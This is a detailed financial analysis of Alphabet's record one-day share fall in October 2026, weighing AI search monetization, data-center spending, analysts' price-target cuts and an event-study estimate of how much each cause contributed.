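Bank of America's own analysis is also the best argument against blaming AI. Post and Bansal estimated that search revenue growth slowed by three percentage points excluding currency movements, compared with about five points as reported. They attributed two of those three points to the comparison with a stronger quarter a year earlier. That leaves about one point, or roughly $570 million of quarterly revenue, for the World Cup, the Asian retailers and AI together, though growth in the number of searches may have hidden a larger effect from AI.

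The two analysts wrote that Google had indicated only a small drag from traffic moving to AI Overviews. But Schindler's answer was about AI Mode, and Google has long said that AI Overviews earn about as much as ordinary search ads, so the analysts may have been using one name for both products. They also thought the drag was "likely bigger" outside the United States, where Google had only begun to add ads to AI answers. Bears can therefore accept Bank of America's figures for the third quarter and still expect AI to matter more later.

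Similar warnings have been wrong before, or at least early. In June 2023 the bank UBS and the research firm Bernstein both downgraded Alphabet over AI search, according to Fortune (2023). UBS expected AI to disrupt a "well oiled search monetization machine" and AI spending to squeeze profit margins. Search growth was accelerating by 2025, and even after the October fall the shares cost more than twice as much as they had at the time of the downgrades. But in the same note, UBS also shared the optimists' view that Google would work out how to earn money from AI search in time, and that the change would be less jarring than the move from desktop computers to phones.

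### Spending that outruns cash

Many news reports that day emphasized spending. Miller attributed the fall to investors' concerns about the cost of AI. According to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026), Casey Newton's technology newsletter Platformer attributed it largely to worries about the scale of Google's data center construction. Dec Mullarkey of the asset manager SLC Management also thought the problem was that spending was outpacing cash.

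Forecasts from the bank Goldman Sachs show how far the gap could widen. 张, in *看了财报后，高盛、摩根大通双双下调谷歌目标价*, a Chinese-language account of the banks' research, gives these figures:

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91 | 203 | 350 |
| Free cash flow | 73 | −13 | −41 |
| Depreciation and amortization | – | 39 | 75 |

Goldman takes Alphabet's "significantly" to mean a rise of more than 70% in 2027. It also expects depreciation and amortization to nearly double, adding $36 billion in expenses. That is almost as much as Alphabet's operating income for the third quarter, so Cloud and advertising would have to grow a good deal to keep profit level.

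金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：降Alphabet目标价至375美元，整体不确定性上升* (2026), which summarizes research by Citi, says that third-quarter operating income was about 6% below expectations. The shortfall was roughly $2.6 billion, of which the new European fines could explain about $1 billion. The losses on Alphabet's shareholdings did not contribute to it, because operating income excludes them.

The 2026 spending plan may not explain the fall, because investors had known about it since July, when at least six firms cut their price targets (Fortune, 2026).

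However, Alphabet's longer-term promises had grown since July, when Fortune counted more than $800 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations, and about $51 billion of support for other companies' data centers. By October, the commitments had reached $1.08 trillion and the data center guarantees $98.5 billion. These promises for later years could still have alarmed investors who had accepted the 2026 spending plan.

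Microsoft reported on the same evening and reduced its full-year forecast of capital spending, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Investing Club Cuts Alphabet Rating While Holding Its Position* (2026). This also made Alphabet's plans to spend much more stand out to investors who were worried about spending.

Alphabet's management told analysts that it expected returns on its investment to stay well above the cost of the money it raises. It accepted that free cash flow and investment would diverge until the shortage of computing capacity eased, 张 reports. It also expected about 55% of Cloud's backlog to become revenue within two years. Goldman puts the backlog at $561 billion, so that would be about $154 billion a year, compared with Cloud's current annual rate of about $123 billion. These contracts are evidence that customers want the capacity, but Goldman forecasts that Alphabet will spend more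 in 2027 alone than they would bring in over the two years.

Ross Mayfield of the investment firm Baird doubted that investors had turned against AI in general because smaller companies did better than the broader market that day, according to Mones. But most small companies have little to do with AI, so their shares could rise even if investors were selling AI stocks. CNBC reported, according to EconoTimes, that investors moved money out of technology and into health care, consumer staples, real estate and utilities, sectors they tend to buy when they want less risk.

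Platformer attributed the fall to spending but focused more on Schindler's answer. A few hours after Alphabet's worst day, the discussion site Reddit said that its traffic from search had fallen meaningfully and that it would push more people to log in. Reddit's shares fell 15%. Newton described a possible loop in which Google's answers keep people on its own pages, websites close off their content and sell access to it in response, and AI answers come to depend on licensed material. Google can afford those licenses better than most of its challengers can. On this view, AI could both make search less profitable and protect Google's lead, and a single day's share price is not enough to separate the two effects.

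### The case that investors overreacted

John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's early years, called the fall a "(complicated) overreaction" the next day. In *Google Crashes, But It Won't Burn* (2026), he accepted that the core business looked vulnerable in the move to AI answers, but thought Google had barely begun to earn money from those answers. Google had fully built AI Mode into its main search product less than two quarters earlier, and its AI ads were even newer.

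He also suspected that Google, which has sold ads for more than twenty years, had been too cautious with them over the past year and could add many more if it needed to. If he is right, AI Mode's earnings are low partly because Google chose to limit ads, and the company should not have lost an eighth of its value when it could earn more next year.

Battelle thought part of the fall had little to do with Google's results. Investors use shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few others to bet on AI as a whole, so worries about AI affect all of them. One source of worry was Anthropic's coming stock market debut. Battelle compared it to AT&T Wireless's in April 2000, then the largest in American history, which took place as the dot-com boom was collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to AP, so the debut itself did not set off the crash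 he feared.

Battelle expects Google to expand its AI advertising over two quarters. He predicts that its earnings call for the first quarter of 2027 will then start a rally in the shares, unless a general market crash makes Google's own progress irrelevant.

The timing is bold, because growth in the first quarter of 2027 will be measured against the 19% growth of a year earlier, the hardest comparison of all. Google could narrow AI Mode's gap considerably and still report slow growth. The fourth quarter of 2026 will be difficult too because, according to 张, management expects currency movements to reduce growth slightly more than they did in the third quarter.

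*Alphabet Lost a Record $500 Billion in a Day* (Jadeja, 2026), published on the investing site 24/7 Wall St., made a more conventional case that the fall was an overreaction. It argued that an accounting loss on shareholdings had hidden a 30% rise in operating income, and that Alphabet was cheap at 13 times earnings, compared with 29 for Microsoft and 22 for Meta.

The article tells readers to ignore losses on shareholdings, but the earnings in its ratio probably include gains on the same kinds of holdings. A price of 13 times earnings means that Alphabet earned about $21.60 a share over four quarters, or an average of $5.40 a quarter. Its third-quarter operating income was only about $3.30 a share before tax, so the earnings must include large gains from outside the main business. On Goldman's forecast of 2027 profit, and after subtracting Alphabet's net cash, the shares cost about 18 times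 earnings.

Bank of America gave a better reason to think the shares were cheap. It calculated that investors were valuing Google's core search business at about 10 times earnings, according to Lichtenberg. The S&P 500 traded at 18.7 times expected earnings, and energy companies, its cheapest sector, traded at 13 times. Investors usually pay so little only for profits they expect to stagnate or shrink, but search revenue was still growing 12% a year.

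The figure of 10 depends heavily on what the analysts think the rest of Alphabet is worth. Suppose a company is worth $190 and earns $10, with $7 from search and $3 from cloud computing. If cloud is worth 40 times its earnings, or $120, the remaining $70 values search at 10 times earnings. If cloud is worth only 25 times its earnings, or $75, the remaining $115 values search at more than 16 times. So the low figure could mean that investors are too gloomy about search, or that Bank of America is more hopeful about Cloud than they are. The bank's forecasts for Alphabet include $75 billion of TPU sales to outside customers in 2027.

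### Ratings and price targets

All four banks in the table cut their price targets after the results. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share should be worth, usually in a year's time. The table also includes the CNBC Investing Club, a service run by the business news channel CNBC. The club owns Alphabet shares and tells its subscribers what it is buying and selling.

| Firm | Old target | New target | Change | Rating | Main reasons |
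|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $430 | $380 | −12% | Buy, unchanged | Slower growth in search, which has high profit margins |
| Citi | $447 | $375 | −16% | Buy, unchanged | More uncertainty overall |
| Goldman Sachs | $435 | $385 | −11% | Buy, unchanged | Lower profit forecasts and a lower multiple of profit |
| JPMorgan | $425 | $375 | −12% | – | Search revenue, currency and capital spending |
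| CNBC Investing Club | $400 | $350 | −12.5% | Cut from 1 to 2 | Waiting for a lower price and more revenue from AI Mode |

The four banks' average target fell 13%, from about $434 to $379, almost exactly as much as the share price. The average was 34% above the share price before the results and 33% above it after the fall, so the banks still expected about the same percentage gain. The cuts are weak evidence that the new price was right, because analysts often move their targets in the direction the price has just moved, and Bank of America based its note on the after-hours price, which already reflected most of the fall.

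To reach its new target, Goldman lowered its forecasts of earnings per share for 2027 and 2028 by only about 3% each, and cut the multiple of operating profit it uses in half of its valuation by 8%, from 26 to 24. Bank of America cut its multiple of earnings by 11%, from 27 to 24, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction in its target. Dividing each of its targets by the multiple used gives earnings of about $15.90 a share before the cut and $15.80 after.

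The banks barely changed their forecasts for Alphabet's profits over the next year or two, but they valued each dollar of those profits less. The multiple of profit that investors will pay depends mostly on what they expect to happen much later, so a small doubt about search in the 2030s can lower Alphabet's value as much as a large disappointment in 2027. For example, an investor who wants a return of 9% a year will pay 20 times next year's cash profit for a business that grows 4% a year forever, because 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) is 20. If the expected growth drops to 3.4%, the multiple falls by 11%, to just under 18.

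However, investors would also pay a lower multiple if they thought the returns on data centers would arrive later or had become less certain. Bank of America cited the slowdown in search as its reason. Citi cited uncertainty more broadly, and expected investors to watch how well AI Overviews and AI Mode make money, how much revenue TPU sales bring in, and how far higher spending in 2027 reduces free cash flow.

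Citi remained positive partly because Alphabet is investing more in what the bank calls "RSI", which probably stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. It hopes this will speed up new models and products. Goldman's team, led by Eric Sheridan, thought the market was undervaluing Alphabet's ability to combine huge computing capacity with apps that reach more than a billion people. But the main risks they listed included disruption of search and the long-term effect of heavy investment on profit margins.

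The CNBC club was the most cautious of the five. It kept its shares because of Cloud's momentum but said it would consider buying more only at 17 to 18 times earnings, down from about 19 at the time. If earnings forecasts did not change, that would mean a share price of roughly $254 to $269, near or below the past year's low of $267.67.

All these firms have business interests that could affect what they say. Large banks compete to arrange share and bond sales, and Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from such sales in the third quarter alone. Regulations separate a bank's analysts from its dealmakers, but the analysts still depend on access to executives at the companies they cover, and they seldom recommend selling. Jadeja reported 57 "buy" or "strong buy" ratings on Alphabet. A fund that owns the shares gains if others buy them, and the CNBC club still had that interest when it cut its rating.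 Investment sites need to attract readers. The article that rated Alphabet a "buy" also carried an advertisement for a list of the ten best stocks, which stated that Alphabet was not on the list.

Jadeja's target of $407.60 partly reflects the banks' targets, because it comes from a formula that gives a 60% weight to the average analyst target, which was $422.36 according to the article. That average is far above the banks' new targets and close to their old ones, so it probably included many targets that analysts had not yet updated.

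Before the results, some analysts thought the share price already reflected the risks to Alphabet's search business. Rosenblatt's Scott Devitt began covering Alphabet on 19 August, and Insider Monkey's *Is Alphabet's Search Risk Really Priced In?* examined his case for a price target of $410. The October fall suggests that the price had not fully reflected those risks, unless spending caused most of the fall or investors overreacted.

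### After 29 October

Battelle reported that Alphabet's shares were down more than another 1% on the morning of 30 October, when other large technology companies were also falling. 樊 (2026) reported in *伯克希尔三季报* on 8 November that the S&P 500 had fallen 5.5% in a month as investors moved large amounts of money out of technology shares. The wider market decline would therefore explain part of any fall in Alphabet's shares during those weeks.

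Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company that Warren Buffett built, was among the largest investors exposed to the fall. It held nearly 106 million Alphabet shares at the end of June, up from 57.8 million three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Berkshire Held $37.8 Billion Alphabet Stake at June 30* (2026). If it still held all of them on 29 October, it lost about $4.4 billion on paper that day.

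Berkshire probably still held most of its Alphabet shares. Across all companies, it sold only about $0.4 billion more in shares than it bought in the third quarter, and Alphabet was one of its five largest holdings at the end of September. 樊 says that Alphabet had become the largest, but may have misread a list that gives the five in alphabetical order. After the fall, 樊 reported remarks in which Greg Abel, Berkshire's chief executive, defended the investment. Abel called Google an important player in AI and said that Berkshire could see the value of AI in the companies it owns.

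Abel did not say whether Berkshire bought or sold Alphabet shares after the fall. Large investment managers in the United States disclose their shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so Berkshire's holdings at the end of December will become public by mid-February 2027.

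## How much of the fall can be attributed to AI Mode

Estimates of what AI Mode cost Google in the third quarter range from well under $0.6 billion, on Bank of America's figures, to a rough upper limit of $1.4 billion. Alphabet's shareholders lost several hundred times as much in a day. A share price depends on all future years as well as one quarter, so comparing the two figures requires converting yearly revenue into market value.

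### What "priced in" means

A share price reflects the cash investors expect the company to produce for its owners, discounted for time and for the risk that the cash may never arrive. The price falls when investors expect less cash or discount it at a higher rate. News is priced in once investors have adjusted their expectations for it.

If the cash grows at a steady rate forever, the sum has a simple form:

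Value = next year's cash ÷ (r − g)

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require, and *g* is the yearly growth of the cash.

The calculations below assume that *r* is 9% and *g* is 4% for Alphabet. The difference is 5 percentage points, so each dollar of yearly cash is worth $20. A loss of about $500 billion then equals a yearly cash shortfall of about $25 billion, growing at 4% a year. That is about 15% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income. The shortfall would be $20 billion if the difference were 4 points and $30 billion if it were 6 points.

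The formula doesn't fit Alphabet well. At the company's value before the fall, $3.97 trillion, it implies nearly $200 billion of cash next year, but Goldman Sachs forecasts negative free cash flow for 2027. Investors are paying for cash that starts low and grows much faster than 4%. The formula is still useful for comparing the size of different disappointments.

### What the missing revenue is worth

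Search revenue was $1.5 billion below the average forecast, or $6 billion a year if the gap lasts. Google Services, the division that includes search, kept about 40% of its revenue as operating profit in the quarter. At that margin, the missing revenue would have produced $2.4 billion a year in profit. Valued at 20 times profit, that is $48 billion, or about a tenth of the fall in market value.

A 40% margin may be too low, because Google's spending on engineers and servers hardly drops when people click on fewer ads. But even if the entire revenue shortfall had been profit, it would be worth $120 billion in market value, about a quarter of the fall.

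AI Mode caused only part of the search slowdown. Bank of America's figures leave about $570 million of quarterly revenue to be explained by AI, the World Cup and the Asian retailers together. On the same assumptions, that revenue is worth $18 billion in market value, and the looser limit of $1.4 billion is worth $45 billion. Both valuations assume that investors had not expected any loss from AI Mode.

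Published forecasts are also an imperfect guide to what investors had priced in. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) quotes Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, as saying that institutional investors had been aiming for Google Cloud growth of more than 115%. That would have meant revenue of about $32.5 billion, $1.8 billion more than Google reported. Cloud may therefore have disappointed the institutions that own most of the shares, even though it beat the analysts' average forecast. At Cloud's 36% margin, a lasting gap of that size is worth about $52 billion, slightly more than the search shortfall is worth.

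### How a small change in growth could explain the rest

The next table starts from Alphabet's value before the results and changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows include the search shortfall.

| Case | Next year's cash | *r* | *g* | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the results | $198.5 billion | 9% | 4% | $3.97 trillion | – |
| The search shortfall lasts | $196.1 billion | 9% | 4% | $3.92 trillion | −$48 billion |
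| Growth is also lower | $196.1 billion | 9% | 3.35% | $3.47 trillion | −$499 billion |
| The required return is also higher | $196.1 billion | 9.65% | 4% | $3.47 trillion | −$499 billion |

A cut of 0.65 percentage points in expected long-term growth is enough to produce the whole fall. Nobody can forecast growth that precisely, so investors could easily have lowered their forecasts by that much after one bad quarter.

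The formula gives the same value whether investors expected slower growth or demanded a higher return for taking more risk. It also does not show why they would expect slower growth. They may have decided that search advertising would grow more slowly, or that the new data centers would cost more or take longer to pay for themselves. Any of these would reduce future cash.

For search alone to explain the fall, its expected growth would have to drop much more. If search provides half of Alphabet's cash, the expected growth of that half would have to drop from 4% to about 2.5%.

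AI Mode could reduce Alphabet's value on that scale in a bad enough case, such as the earlier example in which it lowers search revenue by a fifth over four years. If profit fell in proportion, Alphabet would be worth about $370 billion less today, about three-quarters of the one-day fall.

But investors would have lost that much on 29 October only if they had thought this case impossible on Wednesday and certain by Thursday. If they had raised its probability from 20% to 40%, they would have lost about $74 billion. They had been worrying about AI and search since ChatGPT appeared, so they probably gave it some weight before the results. How much of the fall was due to AI Mode depends on how much that probability changed overnight, which nobody observed.

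### Removing the market's own movement

Finance researchers use event studies to measure how a company's news affects its share price. Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll helped establish the method in *The Adjustment of Stock Prices to New Information* (1969), which examined how share prices behaved around stock splits. Craig MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) is a standard guide.

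The researcher first picks the period in which investors learned the news, here the trading day of 29 October. Data from an earlier period, often several months of daily prices, show how the share normally moves with the market. The researcher uses that relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the news, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

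In this formula, β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. A share with a β of 1.2 typically falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%. α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero. The last step is to check whether the abnormal return is larger than the share's usual daily movements.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. With a β of 1 or 1.2, the abnormal return is about −12.3%, so the market's fall accounts for only about $12 billion of the loss. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) shares are sliding today* (2026) reports only five moves of more than 5% in Alphabet's shares over the previous year.

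The market probably accounts for less than $12 billion of the fall, because Alphabet itself pulled down the S&P 500. Alphabet's loss was about 0.6% of the estimated value of all US shares, so without Alphabet the index would have risen by roughly 0.3%. Measured against that rise, Alphabet's abnormal return is about −13%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reported that eight of the index's 11 sectors rose, which also suggests that the losses were concentrated in a few companies.

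The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which investors use as a starting point for discount rates, fell from 5.05% to 4.94% that day, according to AP. In the formula above, a drop of that size in *r* would by itself raise Alphabet's value by about 2%. The real effect was probably smaller, since other shares rose much less than 2%. If investors still applied a higher discount rate to Alphabet, they must have thought the company itself had become riskier.

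### How other companies' shares moved

A narrower comparison can test whether investors were selling all large technology companies, or all companies that depend on advertising. The StockStory page shows these prices from during Thursday's trading, when Alphabet was down 12.2%:

| Company | Change during trading | News of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +2.7% | Had reported a week earlier |
| Apple | +1.6% | – |
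| Nvidia | −0.9% | – |
| Microsoft | −1.3% | Reported on Wednesday evening |
| Amazon | −3.3% | Due to report on Thursday evening |

The five changes average −0.2%, so comparing Alphabet with its peers instead of the whole market still leaves an abnormal return of about −12%.

Meta is the most useful comparison because it also depends on advertising. Investors had already reacted to Meta's own results by then, which Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* covered on 22 October. If investors had read Alphabet's results as a sign that advertisers were cutting back generally, Meta's shares should have fallen. A general fear of AI spending should have hurt them too, because Meta is spending so heavily on AI that it plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026).

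Meta's rise therefore suggests that the cause was specific to Google, but that cause could have been either search or cash flow. Meta's shares may also have risen because they were partly recovering from their slump a week before, or because investors bet that advertisers would move money from Google to Meta.

Microsoft's search business is too small for its share price to show what investors thought of AI answers. Amazon may be a better test because it sells ads in the search results of its own shop, but its fall on Thursday is hard to interpret. Xinhua reported that Amazon and the chipmaker Intel fell before they published results after the close. Those results cannot explain Thursday's trading, but investors may have been nervous about them.

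Reddit's 15% drop is even weaker evidence, because it came after Alphabet's worst day had ended. Newsroom America's article reverses the order in its opening but gives it correctly further down.

Other large falls in technology shares had separate causes. Dow Jones' *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026) reported that the software company ServiceNow fell about 27%, its largest percentage loss on record, after a disappointing subscription forecast. The chipmaker Marvell fell 13% amid reports that it was close to buying Lumentum, which makes optical parts. Those losses helped pull down the Nasdaq, so Alphabet's bad news spread less than the index's 1.4% fall suggests.

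Some of Alphabet's fall probably spread to its rivals. The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026), a Bloomberg market report, linked the wider slide to renewed doubts about AI companies. This is a known problem with using rivals as a benchmark, because if Alphabet's results caused part of a rival's fall, subtracting that fall understates the effect of the results. The rivals fell by only 0.2% on average, so the error here is small.

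### Why the loss cannot be divided among the causes

An event study produces one number for each event. On the evening of 28 October investors learned about search revenue, YouTube, Cloud, free cash flow, new fines, long-term commitments and the spending planned for 2027. The abnormal return of −12.3% is the sum of their reactions to all of it. Search might have taken off 10 points and cash flow 4, with Cloud adding back 2, or search might have taken off 3 points, cash flow 7 and Cloud 2. Both breakdowns fit the share price equally well. Researchers usually avoid this problem by excluding events in which a company released other important news at the same time.

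The causes may also have increased each other's effect on the share price. Suppose weak search alone would have lowered the shares by 5% and the cash shortfall alone by 4%, but together they lowered them by 12%. The extra 3 points couldn't be attributed to either cause alone. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion described this kind of interaction in a note quoted by MarketWatch, writing that "continued cash burn gets harder to justify" if the core business isn't growing to make up for it.

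Comparing several quarters is a common way around the problem, since the causes may not always move together. In 2026 they did:

| Results published in | Share price the next day | Growth in search revenue | Growth in Cloud revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +9.3% | 19% | 63% | +$10.1 billion |
| July | −7.1% | 17% | 82% | −$5.9 billion |
| October | −12.6% | 12% | 103% | −$9.1 billion |

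Search growth and free cash flow worsened each quarter, and so did the market's reaction. The shares fell in July when search had barely slowed, which suggests that investors care a great deal about cash flow. But by October search had slowed much more, while free cash flow worsened less than it had in July. Three quarters are far too few to estimate each effect separately, and Google had not disclosed AI Mode's lower earnings in either of the first two.

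### Before and after Schindler spoke

The timing of the fall gives some evidence of how much AI Mode contributed, because Alphabet published its written results before Schindler commented on AI Mode's monetization. The results came out about half an hour before the call, which began at 4:30 p.m. with presentations. Schindler made the comment in answer to an analyst, so he is unlikely to have made it before 5 p.m.

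The share price at various times, all in New York, was as follows:

| Time | Share price | Fall since Wednesday's close | Portion of the final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, by about 5 p.m. | $295.20 | 9.1% | 72% |
| Wednesday, 6:29 p.m. | $289.95 | 10.8% | 85% |
| Thursday, 9:35 a.m. | $281.37 | 13.4% | 106% |
| Thursday, 11:15 a.m. | – | 11.8% | 93% |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. | $283.82 | 12.6% | 100% |

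ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), an AP report, gives the earliest price, from within an hour of the close, and does not mention AI Mode. The 11:15 figure comes from ABC News' *A potentially historic drop for Alphabet's stock drags the US market lower* (2026).

Almost three-quarters of the fall had therefore happened before Schindler is likely to have given his answer. The remaining $11.38 a share is worth about $140 billion, or 28% of the loss. If his answer had caused all of the fall after 5 p.m., it would have reduced Alphabet's market value by that amount.

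It was probably less than that. Ashkenazi commented on 2027 spending on the same call, and analysts published their notes that night. The shares also stopped falling for a time after the call. MarketWatch reported them down about 10% at 8:17 p.m., in an article that already mentioned AI Mode's lower monetization, and they did not reach their lower prices until Thursday morning. But after-hours prices come from relatively few trades, and many large investors wait for the market to open, so investors may have reacted slowly to Schindler's answer.

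The test applies only to Schindler's words. The written results had already shown that search growth had slowed to 12%, and investors had suspected for years that AI might hurt search. Some of those who sold at 4:10 p.m. may have done so because of AI Mode without having heard anything about its earnings.

Investors may also have feared that AI products other than AI Mode would hurt Google's business. Nick Jones, an analyst at BNP Paribas, wrote that evening that the results had probably revived fears that ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent would take searches away from Google, MarketWatch reported. Investors also worry about AI agents that shop on a person's behalf, because an agent that does the browsing has little need for ads.

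Schindler's answer may even have reassured investors with those fears, because searches that move to AI Mode stay with Google. TechSpot also quotes him as saying that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. If he is right, fewer than half of AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches, so AI Mode would reduce total revenue only if it earned less than half as much per query as the searches it replaces. Google has not published figures to support the claim.

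Schindler's answer could therefore have pushed the shares down or limited their fall. Matching minute-by-minute prices to the recording of the call would show which way the shares moved as he spoke.
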